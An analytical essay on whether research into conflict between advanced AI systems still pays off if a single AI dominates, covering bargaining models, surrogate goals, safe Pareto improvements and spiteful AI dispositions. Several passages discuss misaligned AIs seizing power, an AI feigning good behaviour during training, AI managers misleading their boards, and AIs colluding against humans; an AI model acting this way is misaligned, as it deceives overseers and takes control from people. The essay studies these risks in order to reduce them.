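# Does AI Conflict Research Still Matter if One AI Dominates?

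## What AI conflict research is and why a single dominant AI would challenge it

AI conflict research aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to fight, threaten one another or fail to reach agreements. Researchers in the field expect such systems to negotiate and compete on behalf of states, companies or goals of their own, with far more at stake than in any human dispute so far. Much general alignment work aims at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their overseers want. Conflict research addresses a different problem, because two systems could each serve their overseers faithfully and still go to war with each other.

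The obvious objection is that a conflict needs at least two parties. If one AI system, or one group controlling one, gains power that nobody else can match, it will have no equal to fight, and years of preparation for wars between equals would seem wasted.

### One power or several

A unipolar outcome is a future in which one actor holds power that no other actor on Earth can match. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors of comparable power shape events on Earth. These actors may be AI systems or groups of people assisted by AI.

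The singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a stricter notion than unipolarity. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a machine, since a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces would qualify. It could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, refers to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives a looser requirement, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

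The difference between the two notions matters for the objection because a singleton can by definition put down any challenge, so serious conflict on Earth is close to impossible once one exists. An AI that is merely stronger than everyone else may still face states or rival systems that could hurt it, and whether they would fight is an empirical question. The definition of a singleton also depends on distance. Bostrom notes that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth, while many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

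### How capable agents come to fight

The fullest early statement of the research programme came in January 2020 from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that studies how to reduce risks of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is about "cooperation failures" among actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cooperation failures are potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in how these actors deal with one another. They include destructive war, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over a long time, such as an arms race in which both sides would be better off disarmed but neither will disarm alone. People with narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in these ways, as could autonomous machines.

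The word "inefficiency" carries the main puzzle. War destroys things, so there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and capable agents should be able to find it. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons in 1995 why rational agents might fight anyway:

- They hold private information about their strength or their chances of winning, and have an incentive to misrepresent it.
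- They cannot credibly commit to the terms of a settlement.
- They cannot divide what they are fighting over.

Clifton sets aside the last of these with an example adapted from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One of them would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to its opponent. If both trust a simulator that reproduces these odds, they can let a simulated war decide who gets the whole territory, which is worth *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d* to them. Each side saves *c* without having to divide the territory. With a territory worth 100, a 60 per cent chance of victory and a cost of 20, war is worth 40 and 20 to the two sides, while the simulated war is worth 60 and 40. The remaining explanations for real wars are that the sides may disagree about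 *p* or may not trust each other to honour the result.

The same model makes the objection from dominance precise. A country that surrenders gets nothing, so the weaker side prefers to fight only when (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *c*. In the numerical example, it gives up once its opponent's chance of victory passes 80 per cent. A wide enough gap in power therefore ends the fighting without research on bargaining, provided that both sides know how wide the gap is and the weaker side expects to lose only the territory if it surrenders.

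Extortion works differently from a contest over territory. In Clifton's threat game, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Since carrying out the threat after a refusal only hurts both sides, a target that thinks the threatener is rational may refuse, expecting a bluff. But a threatener can make the threat credible by removing its own ability to back down, or by building a reputation across many encounters. If the target has meanwhile committed to never giving in, the threatener carries out the threat and both suffer harm that neither wanted.

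Researchers in the field worry a good deal about incompatible commitments of this kind, because AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If there is a delay before either can verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, for a total of 120 per cent.

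Some experiments on toy problems support this view. In an overview of its work on multi-agent systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes testing a learning algorithm in a game where two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Agents from separate training runs often reached outcomes that were worse for both than an available alternative. The same algorithm did not have this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome looks like cooperation. These simple games provide little evidence about how often powerful systems would fail, but they show that an agent can learn to cooperate with its training partners and then fail with a stranger that learned a different, equally reasonable way to cooperate. If there were only one AI developer, agents would encounter fewer such strangers.

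### What the research tries to change

One proposal for blunting threats is the surrogate goal. An agent adopts an additional goal that its overseers don't care about, such as keeping a certain harmless button from being pressed, and responds to threats against that goal as it would have responded to threats against what they do value. Extortionists then threaten to press the button, and if bargaining fails and they carry out the threat, the only result is that the button is pressed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann published it under its present name in 2017. The threatener must believe that the agent's change of goals is genuine and find the surrogate at least as attractive a target as the original, which is why Clifton makes the surrogate slightly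 easier to threaten.

Safe Pareto improvements generalise this idea. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party ends up at least as well off as under their default strategies, whatever happens. Surrogate goals are meant to be one example. Another is an agreement to bargain just as hard as before but, if the talks fail, to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni finds these changes attractive because the parties need not first agree on what a fair split would be, and because his examples leave each side's demands unchanged.

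Whether agents would accept such an arrangement is less settled. One side may fear that its opponent will demand more once failure is less harmful. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. These conditions include assumptions about what the agents believe about opponents who opt out, and the 2026 agenda lists those assumptions among the points that still need work.

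Other researchers study the preferences of AI systems. Conflict-prone preferences, such as spite or a desire to punish, make an agent more willing to fight or harm others, and some humans clearly have them. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that they may have evolved because a willingness to harm others can deter rule-breaking, signal resolve in a dispute, or weaken a rival. AI systems that learn by competing with one another might face similar pressures. The researchers aim to learn how training produces these preferences and how to prevent them, if possible even in systems whose other goals are not what their developers intended.

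Some of these lines of work depend more on a second party than others do. A surrogate goal is useful only if somebody makes threats, but a spiteful AI can harm anyone within its power even if it has no rival.

### Who does the work, and why

Much of this research comes from people whose first concern is suffering. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, meaning suffering that is large even compared with what the long-term future as a whole might contain. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that no agent causes, as among wild animals, and suffering that an agent causes on purpose. Conflict mainly involves the last kind, because an extortionist who wants leverage over a compassionate opponent has a reason to threaten what that opponent most wants to prevent. With enough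 resources, the threat could involve vast numbers of minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore counts catastrophic conflict among the most plausible causes of astronomical suffering. It argues that people with other values should also care, since a war between AI systems could kill everyone or waste much of what civilisation might have achieved, but it grants that the case is clearer for those who put suffering first.

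Cooperative AI is a broader field with more everyday motives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its examples are self-driving cars merging into traffic and governments preparing for a pandemic. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues also warn that the skills that help agents cooperate, such as the ability to make binding commitments, are close to the skills that help them coerce. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The report's contributors come from some thirty institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Oxford.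 They stress that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

The objection from dominance is more serious for researchers who justify their work by its effect on the very long run, because a unipolar outcome could remove the wars they most want to prevent. Hammond and colleagues are concerned largely with agents that already trade assets or advise military commanders, and better behaviour from those agents would be worth having whoever came to dominate later. The two groups overlap. Clifton is among the organisers of the 2025 report, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) included a seminar on safe Pareto improvements.

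The Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities have shifted since 2020, though its review of 2025 still described its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. According to its *Research* page, two agendas now cover most of the work. Under the agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center plans to test whether current models endorse rash commitments that would rule such improvements out, study when agents would accept them, and prepare for AI systems that can take over part of the research. The page describes the 2020 agenda as still influential, especially for this work, which most obviously depends on having another agent to bargain with. The *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models and how to steer them. It is less exposed to the objection about a single dominant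 AI because it includes motives to cause suffering even where there is no conflict, whereas the Center's earlier empirical work concentrated on suffering that results from conflict.

### What proponents concede

The 2020 agenda anticipated this objection in its section on the distribution of power. Clifton accepts that, for someone who wants to reduce cooperation failures, a unipolar transition is at first sight preferable to one that leaves power spread out. The more likely a single dominant actor is, the less likely conflict is, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance", which leaves open the possibility of conflict before then. Clifton adds that the analysis is probably not so simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest, and asks which policies could shift the distribution without feeding an arms race. Still,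 if dominance by itself makes conflict rarer, conflict research has less to prevent, which weakens its proponents' case.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges went further and classed bargaining failure between AI systems as a multipolar existential risk, meaning one that arises only in scenarios with several systems. The article's main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to total nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Torges compares two remedies, designing separate systems to be compatible and having the developers build a single system together, and leans towards the single system because it would eliminate bargaining between AIs. A footnote allows one exception, acausal bargaining, in which agents with no contact take account of each other's reasoning. Torges envisages a voluntary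 merger that every developer joins, which is gentler than one system conquering the others. But either route would largely remove the risk as the article defines it, because only one system would be left.

But proponents think the research would also be useful if one AI dominates. It could affect conflicts before the AI dominates, the AI's dealings with weaker actors, the dispositions it ends up with, and its encounters with alien civilisations or with agents it cannot causally interact with. Does each of these uses still apply without several comparable powers on Earth? Could work done now change the outcome? If both are true, how much expected value is left?

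## The case that conflict research pays off in both kinds of future

The hedging argument is that conflict research is worth funding even though nobody knows whether one power will come to dominate, because the research pays off in both multipolar and unipolar outcomes. If several powers emerge, the research could help prevent wars among them, and if only one does, proponents expect it to be useful in other ways.

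No leading proponent seems to have made this argument in one place. A reader has to piece it together from research agendas, a list of project ideas and a fundraising appeal. Many of the relevant remarks concern some other kind of uncertainty.

### What proponents have claimed

In its 2021 overview of work on multi-agent systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk called greater cooperativeness in powerful systems "robustly valuable" for everybody who wants to shape the long-run future. The Center meant people with different values, and as support it cited research agendas whose authors had motives other than preventing suffering. DiGiovanni similarly suggests that someone unsure which moral view is correct may do best to choose a project that many views count as good, even if few rank it first. Both claims are about differences or uncertainty in values, not the number of powers, so neither shows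 that the research stays valuable when there is only one power.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden considers a different uncertainty, whether humanity will align its AI systems. He introduces his series *Project ideas for making transformative AI go well* by saying that most of the projects would be valuable even if aligned AI were certain, and that some would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable. The last article in the series, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), comes closest to the hedging argument. In it he asks what traits people should want in misaligned AIs that seize power. One answer is traits that leave other actors better off by their own standards, preferably without the AI losing much. These actors could be humans who still have a chance of stopping a takeover, aliens, distant agents with whom the AI has no causal contact, or rival misaligned AIs on Earth.

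Finnveden thinks there is less reason to care about the values of rival AIs than about those of humans, aliens or distant agents. His ranking favours the hedging argument, since a unipolar outcome removes the rival AIs but not the aliens or distant agents. But he is ranking whose interests deserve weight, and a war between two AIs could be disastrous for bystanders even if we care little about the AIs themselves. He also describes the other actors as "comparably powerful", and no one else on Earth would be as powerful as a dominant AI.

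Clifton's concession in 2020 that a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely is still the most direct statement about how the number of powers matters. In its fundraising appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk recommended its conflict research to donors partly because it addresses failures that arise in multipolar scenarios. But the Center also described alien civilisations as a consideration for its work on conflict, and acausal interactions as a reason why much of its work on cooperation might become particularly valuable. Proponents have explicitly argued that such work is valuable under different moral views and whether or not alignment succeeds, but the claim that it is also valuable however power is distributed is a natural extension of what they wrote.

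### Six uses in a unipolar outcome

A unipolar use is a way in which conflict research could have value in a unipolar outcome. Proponents' writings suggest six:

- **Conflict during consolidation:** rivals may fight while one AI is still on its way to dominance.
- **Bargaining between humans and the dominant AI:** people may still have something to offer or withhold, so both sides could gain from a settlement.
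- **Extortion by weaker actors:** an actor that could never win a war may still be able to threaten something the dominant AI values.
- **Dispositions:** a spiteful or vengeful AI could do enormous harm without having any rival.
- **Alien civilisations:** an AI that dominates Earth could later meet a power from elsewhere.
- **Acausal interactions:** the AI may take account of the reasoning of agents that it can never meet, and they of its reasoning.

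The first use follows from how peace settlements fail when power is shifting. In a comment on an online version of the 2020 agenda, Clifton explained why a state might start a preventive war. A state that expects to lose ground cannot rely on its growing rival to honour a settlement later, so it may prefer to fight while it is still relatively strong. This can happen even if both sides know each other's strength and could divide what they are fighting over. An approaching unipolar outcome would be an extreme shift in power.

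In an article for Forethought, Finnveden argues that a dominant AI bargaining with humans would give up very little by leaving them the solar system, if it cares about resources throughout the universe. It could probably also monitor them with little effort to make sure they never competed with it. He thinks it reasonably likely that humans would survive this way because of trade between the AI and distant civilisations. Without such trade, humans could still survive if the AI had some concern for them. Developers could improve the odds by making the AI less likely to want to harm people, or less likely to care a great deal about what happens on Earth in the next few years.

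A weaker party can extort a stronger one. Clifton proposes case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, and in the first two the threatener is often far weaker than its target. He also distinguishes threats against an AI's resources from threats against what its human overseers ultimately value, and thinks the second kind might be much worse. If a dominant AI's overseers were compassionate, anyone who could still cause suffering could make the second kind of threat.

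Dominance makes an AI's dispositions more important. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with vengeful motives could create suffering on a huge scale once it had enough power to stop others from interfering. The first AI able to defeat its competitors and lock in its goals might also make those motives permanent. Proponents have been giving this line of work more attention. In *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, an invitation to applicants, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it planned to make its persona research a significant focus.

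The two remaining uses concern contact with aliens and acausal interactions with distant agents. In 2022 a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk modelled how likely a civilisation from Earth would be to encounter aliens, mainly to help the organisation set priorities. For acausal interactions, the Center starts from the proposal that agents should act on a compromise among the values of many agents across the universe. If that is right, even an aligned AI needs to cooperate well with agents whose values differ from its own. Clifton suggests that getting AI systems to reason correctly about such decisions may matter even more than giving them the right goals, because the number of distant agents could be vast.

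These uses could be valuable even if, as a sceptic may suspect, proponents came up with some of them only to defend the research against the objection.

### When the work would make a difference

An opportunity for conflict doesn't show that research would change the result. In 2022, according to its fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a summary of its thinking on when technical work to reduce AI conflict makes a difference. The reasoning depends on two necessary conditions:

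1. AI systems do not always avoid conflict, even though it is materially costly.
2. Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for conflict research to make a difference.

"Conflict" here means conflict that is costly from a human point of view. The first condition can hold in two ways. The AIs may not regard the conflict as costly, meaning that there is no outcome they would all prefer to it. Or they may be capable enough to fight but not to overcome problems of private information, commitment and incompatible demands, perhaps because the computations are too hard. Early in a multipolar race, an AI might even consider it too risky to adopt the technology that would make cooperation possible.

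For a world with one dominant AI, the condition becomes that the AI does not always avoid harmful conflict with weaker actors, alien civilisations or agents beyond causal contact. The AI no longer faces the pressure of a race between equals, but it also has less to lose by fighting. In Clifton's model of war over a territory worth 100, suppose that the dominant AI would win with a probability of 99 per cent and lose 0.5 by fighting. War is then worth 98.5 to the AI, and a simulated war is worth 99. The AI therefore gains only 0.5 from peace, even if war would destroy the other side.

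If the weaker side surrenders, the AI gets the full 100 and has no reason to fight. But suppose the AI is spiteful and values the harm it does in war at 2. War is then worth 100.5 to it, so even complete surrender would not satisfy it, and conflict isn't costly by its own standards. Peace can also fail because the weaker side doesn't trust the AI's offer, since nobody on Earth could punish a dominant AI for breaking its word.

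The second condition separates conflict research from general alignment work. Conflict research would be redundant if aligning AIs with their overseers were enough to prevent every conflict that technical work could prevent, and if nothing could be done without alignment. Alignment would not be enough if aligned AIs could still start conflicts that none of their overseers would endorse on reflection. They might lock in designs that cannot solve problems of trust and information, or unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences. A catastrophe might also leave overseers unable to correct an AI that had misunderstood them. Technical research cannot, however, repair the motives of people who deliberately order an unjustified war.

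With one dominant AI, the insufficiency half of the condition becomes the claim that the AI could still enter a conflict its overseers would not endorse, even though it tries to do what they want. Part of the multipolar case no longer applies, because no second group of overseers has a comparable system and opposed interests. The remaining risks are that the AI handles threats from weaker actors badly, misreads its overseers, or carries poor bargaining habits into an encounter with aliens or distant agents.

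If the dominant AI is misaligned, conflict research pays off only if developers could still have made that AI less prone to conflict. Crude changes to its training, made before it learned to feign good behaviour, might have kept it from becoming spiteful. Finnveden argues similarly in his article for Forethought that corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept human correction, may be very hard to instil, but that this would not imply that spitefulness is equally hard to remove. He estimates that the chance to influence many such traits makes the study of AI personalities closer to three times as exciting than to a hundred times.

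The Center on Long-Term Risk argued in 2021 that preventing catastrophic conflict should be feasible, since it should be easier than preventing conflict and also getting everything else people want from AI. But the Center admitted that preventing conflict once alignment has otherwise failed may be harder than lowering the risk of misalignment in the first place. The best way to reduce conflict might also be to work on the more general problems of alignment and cooperation.

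The hedging argument thus relies on conflict research being useful in different ways depending on whether the dominant AI is aligned. Most of the research's remaining value comes from the AI's dealings with other agents if it is aligned, while much of the value comes from the AI's dispositions if it is misaligned. In both cases, the conditions show only that the research could matter. Whether it is worth choosing depends on how often it would matter, how much it would change, and what else the same people could do.

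### How much the unipolar uses must be worth

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance of a unipolar outcome. Let *vM* be the value of a unit of conflict research in a multipolar outcome, *vU* its value in a unipolar outcome, and *c* the expected value of the best alternative use of the same effort. The research is worth choosing if

(1 − *p*) × *vM* + *p* × *vU* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *vM* is 10 and *c* is 4. If the research is worthless in a unipolar outcome (*vU* is 0), it beats the alternative only when *p* is below 0.6. Above 0.6, it beats the alternative only if it is also useful enough in a unipolar outcome.

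| Chance of a unipolar outcome (*p*) | Contribution from multipolar outcomes | Value of *vU* at which the research beats the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 0 is enough |
| 0.6 | 4 | anything above 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | above about 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | above about 3.7 |

Someone who puts the chance of a unipolar outcome at 30 per cent doesn't need to appeal to aliens or acausal interactions to justify the research. At 70 per cent, a unit of work has to be worth about a seventh as much in a unipolar outcome as in a multipolar one. At 95 per cent, it has to be worth more than a third as much, and nearly all of the justification comes from the unipolar uses. Two people could therefore agree about every one of these uses but disagree about funding because they differ on how likely a unipolar outcome is.

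*vU* is a sum over the six uses. Each use contributes the chance that its situation arises, multiplied by the difference a unit of research would make and by what is at stake. A very large stake could dominate the sum even at a tiny probability, which raises difficulties.

A single pair of values is also too coarse to cover all conflict research. Suppose that work on surrogate goals is worth 10 in a multipolar outcome and 0.5 in a unipolar one, while work on preventing spite is worth 6 and 5. At *p* = 0.3, surrogate goals are the better choice, at 7.15 against 5.7. At *p* = 0.7, work on surrogate goals is worth 3.35, less than the alternative, while work on spite is worth 5.3, still more than the alternative. The hedging argument could therefore hold for one part of the field and fail for another, so a funder who expects one power to dominate has reason to change the mix of research before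 giving up on the whole field.

The value of the alternative may also depend on the outcome, since aligning a single system plausibly matters more when one system dominates. If the best alternative is worth 3 in a multipolar outcome and 5 in a unipolar one, its expected value at *p* = 0.7 is 4.4. For conflict research to be the better choice, *vU* must then be above 2 instead of 1.4.

*vU* could also be negative. Clifton warns that a better understanding of credible commitments might make threats more effective. More cooperative AIs might also find it easier to collude against humans, and one group of AIs could come to dominate this way. If *vU* is −1, the research beats the original alternative only when *p* is below about 0.55.

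Conflict research has another benefit that doesn't fit neatly into either term. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that research on the obstacles to cooperation could help show how likely several powers are to persist indefinitely. A better estimate of that probability, *p*, would help funders choose between projects whichever outcome they eventually faced.

### Whether the research is a hedge

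A hedge pays when the main bet fails. The owner of a business that suffers in wet summers might buy rain insurance, which pays out when the business does badly. An investment that earns a lot in dry summers and a little in wet ones would pay in both cases, but it would make the owner's income more dependent on the weather.

With the illustrative values above, conflict research resembles the second investment. If *vU* is 2 and *p* is 0.7, the research has a higher expected value than the alternative, at 4.4, but it is worth 10 in a multipolar outcome and only 2 in a unipolar one. A funder whose other projects also depend on a multipolar outcome would become more dependent on that outcome by supporting it. To hedge against one power's dominance, that funder would need work that is worth more in a unipolar outcome, such as research on how to keep a single dominant actor accountable.

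None of this changes the decision for a funder who cares only about expected value, because the formula already counts both payoffs. But it does matter to someone who wants to avoid nearly all of their work turning out useless.

Conflict research can still be a true hedge for people who have mostly prepared for one powerful AI, because it is useful if several powers emerge instead. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk observed that people in AI safety had concentrated on single systems, or on one system and its human users, and that few had the relevant expertise in interactions among several systems. This argument works even if conflict research has no value in a unipolar future (*vU* = 0), provided that a multipolar outcome is likely enough.

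Conflict research can also hedge against the failure of alignment. In his article for Forethought, Finnveden lists proposals for giving AIs better dispositions under the heading "Backup plans for misaligned AI", and he stresses that all of them would be significantly worse than succeeding at alignment. They are valuable mainly if alignment fails, which might include a takeover by a single AI. Work to prevent spite is therefore the part of conflict research that comes closest to a hedge if one AI dominates, and its value in that case depends on whether developers can shape the dispositions of a system they have failed to align.

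## The case that the unipolar uses are a rescue

A sceptic can accept that all six unipolar uses are possible and still suspect that proponents collected them to save a research programme they already wanted to pursue. No critic seems to have published this case in full. Parts of it come from debates about related work, such as training AI agents to cooperate with each other, and other parts from people who support conflict research but worry much less about conflict if one AI dominates.

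### If alignment settles nearly everything

Critics argue that the effort spent on conflict research should have gone into alignment, whether or not the dominant AI turns out to be aligned. If it tries to do what its overseers want, it already has good reason to avoid a pointless war, warn them about threats and ask what they would concede. If it bargains badly, it can study bargaining. If it is misaligned, its overseers have already lost far more than better bargaining could recover.

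Several alignment researchers have defended a version of this argument even for worlds with many powerful AIs, where conflict research should be most useful. In 2021 they debated a scenario in which companies hand their management to AI systems. The automated companies trade ever faster, and boards stop checking decisions because checks would leave their firms behind. Industry eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The researcher who proposed the scenario blamed a failure of bargaining, since every board wanted all the others to slow down but they never agreed to do so. Critics replied that an AI manager that keeps its board content while leading it to its death is plainly misaligned. An aligned manager would explain the danger and work as hard to secure food for its shareholders as to build factories.

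One of these critics added that aligned AI advisers would also warn governments. A handful of states have the power to restrain companies and force a slowdown, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, aligning individual systems reasonably well removes most of the risk. Technical research on groups of learning agents adds little, because aligned systems could do it themselves once they were capable enough, and the more important coordination problems arise earlier, among the people developing AI.

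A defender of conflict research answered with a scenario for a war that nobody wants. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be good at making them. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger commitments, the leaders agree, and a crisis sets the commitments off too quickly for anyone to step in. The critic doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so poor at forecasting disaster. The defender was less sure, because leaders might assume that a system that excels elsewhere also excels at this, or might deploy it in a hurry because of competition. States have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

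The two did not agree, but the critic's position is stronger if there is only one dominant AI. In both stories people give up control because a rival would not wait for them, and in the second the war continues partly because neither side knows how determined the other is. A dominant AI has no rival that gains from its delay, so it can consult its overseers before it commits to anything, and they have time to test its judgement first. If alignment removes most of the risk among several powers, it should remove even more when there is only one.

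The argument is weaker where it treats alignment as all or nothing. A system that decides correctly 99.99 per cent of the time will still make about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions. A dominant AI could serve its overseers well in most respects and still commit itself too readily when threatened. Critics can reply that this is a reason to do more alignment research of every kind. Proponents then have to show that bargaining mistakes are unusually harmful or unusually easy to prevent. They have an argument for the harm, because an extortionist threatens whatever the target most wants to protect.

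Alignment with overseers also leaves open who the overseers are. Developers who want one AI to serve many people must combine conflicting goals and stop people from gaining influence by misreporting what they want. Even researchers who think alignment would prevent most conflicts accept that this takes extra technical work. This bargaining problem arises even with only one AI, so proponents could add it to their list. But the relevant tools come mostly from voting theory and mechanism design, the study of rules that give people a reason to be honest, and less from research on war and extortion.

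A reviewer of the 2020 agenda pointed out that a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people has no obvious reason to make them suffer. The reviewer thought the agenda sensible for those who consider astronomical suffering far worse than extinction, but thought everyone else would do better to work on the danger of an indifferent AI, which seemed more likely and easier to address by technical means. Another researcher objected that indifference could still cause suffering on a vast scale, for instance if an intergalactic civilisation spent 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations of wild nature. That is a fair point about suffering, but it doesn't support the case for conflict research, because better bargaining would not stop an AI from running those simulations.

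A spiteful AI is different because it isn't indifferent. Critics could say that preventing spite is just alignment, since it means controlling what an AI wants, but this is mostly a dispute about labels. A funder needs to know whether researchers can keep spite out of a system they have otherwise failed to align, and whether anyone else would do that work.

### A surprising overlap

Conflict research grew out of concern about worlds with several powerful AIs. It would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also among the best ways to prepare for a world with only one. Effective altruists call such a coincidence suspicious convergence. Suppose an opera lover argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. A friend says she cares about human welfare instead, and he replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but he has more likely found a new reason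 to keep supporting the opera.

The suspicion has a statistical basis. If twenty projects are ranked on two unrelated outcomes, the best project for one has a 1 in 20 chance of also being the best for the other. A positive correlation between the rankings raises that chance, but usually not enough to make a match likely. For example, fast runners tend to throw well, but the fastest are rarely the best throwers. This is partly because top athletes train for one event at the expense of the other, and partly because many people run nearly as fast and one of them probably has a better arm. A match is less surprising if there are only a few projects, if the two outcomes are very closely related, or if a few projects are far better than the rest.

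How much this weakens the hedging argument depends on how valuable its proponents claim conflict research would be in a unipolar outcome. They don't need it to be the best project there. In the earlier numerical example, with a 70 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome, the research had to be worth only about 1.4 in that outcome, against 4 for the best alternative. An overlap that modest isn't suspicious. At 95 per cent, the research had to be worth about 3.7, nearly as much as the best alternative, in a kind of world it wasn't designed for. So the more confident people are that one AI will dominate, the more suspicious they should be of the claim that conflict research would be valuable enough in that case.

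One test for bias is whether people change their projects when they change their minds. Somebody who comes to expect a single power should shift from work on bargaining between equals towards work on spite. If they recommend the same projects for new reasons, motivated reasoning is a good explanation. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a mixed record on this test. Its persona agenda, which covers traits such as spite, fits an organisation that takes unipolar outcomes seriously. But its other main agenda is still about bargaining, and the Center may have turned to personas for another reason, such as language models making them easier to study.

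Proof that the proponents are biased would be a reason to discount their estimates, but it would not make their arguments false. The discount should be larger for uses such as acausal interactions, where nobody can check the estimates against experience. Critics can be biased too, since someone who has spent a career on alignment has a motive to conclude that alignment covers everything.

### Second powers under other names

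Critics could also object that several of the uses depend on reintroducing the opponent that dominance was supposed to remove. No prominent critic appears to have made this argument in print, but some supporters of conflict research reason similarly. One of them, who regards war between AIs as a major source of s-risk, was less worried about a takeover by a single AI, because they thought that a conflict needs at least two sides and that humans are too weak and disorganised to be much of an adversary. This supporter was unsure of the conclusion and knew that the reasoning left out aliens and acausal interactions.

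Others defend the research on the grounds that there may be several powers from the start. *utopia in the fog*, an essay on the EA Forum, considers a future with many agents probable if no single superintelligence emerges. Its first example is the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy run by emulations of human brains. In the 2021 debate, the researcher who blamed bargaining failures estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct this century through a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology. The same researcher put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. Anyone who accepts those odds can defend research on bargaining without mentioning unipolar uses.

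Whether the complaint is fair depends on who the other party is in each use.

| Unipolar use | Other party | Does it need comparable powers on Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict during consolidation | Rivals that have not yet lost | Yes, for a time |
| Bargaining between humans and the dominant AI | People with something to offer or withhold | No, but people need some leverage |
| Extortion by weaker actors | Anyone who can harm something the AI values | No, but the AI's control must have gaps |
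| Dispositions | Victims, who may be powerless | No |
| Alien civilisations | A power from elsewhere | No |
| Acausal interactions | Distant agents that the AI never meets | No |

Taken literally, the complaint is correct about only one use, conflict during consolidation. A looser version applies more widely. People can bargain with a dominant AI, and extortionists can threaten it, only while they still have something to use against it. Both uses therefore become less valuable as the AI becomes more dominant, and a true singleton might leave very little of either. Conflict with alien civilisations or distant agents doesn't depend on how completely the AI controls Earth, but nobody has confirmed that either exists. Only the work on dispositions needs no opponent, on Earth or elsewhere.

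### When the ideas appeared

Critics sometimes conflate this complaint with the charge that proponents invented the uses after they heard the objection, but the two are independent. Surrogate goals are an early idea but are useless unless somebody makes threats, and a use proposed last week might need no opponent.

We can test the charge of late invention by checking dates. Clifton's concession in the January 2020 agenda shows that the objection was in print by then. It is so obvious that people probably thought of it much earlier.

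The idea that a lone AI might deal with distant agents is older than the agenda. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, offered it as a fallback in case developers could not work out in time how to give an AI good values. They would also make the AI want something that takes very few resources to make but that it cannot make everywhere itself. His example is a small data file, called a "cookie", in every Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe that can be observed from one place. Alien AIs could make the file, and in return the AI on Earth would let them influence some of its actions. If some of the aliens cared about beings like us, they might use that influence to help us.

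Bostrom was trying to solve the problem of giving a single AI good values, and his paper appeared five years before the agenda, so it is implausible that his idea was an excuse for conflict research. But his proposal isn't conflict research, because it concerns which goals to give an AI. Its purpose is to secure a better future for humanity if the first choice of goals fails, whether or not anyone would otherwise have fought.

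Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (August 2017) argued that people who care about distant civilisations should take those civilisations' values into account, because doing so makes it more likely that similar reasoners elsewhere will do the same. He recommended promoting moral reflection, moral pluralism and ordinary cooperation, and making sure that our smarter descendants cooperate with distant agents in this way. A single dominant AI could be one of those descendants. This argument is closer to a reason for conflict research, since it recommends promoting ordinary cooperation. It too came before the agenda.

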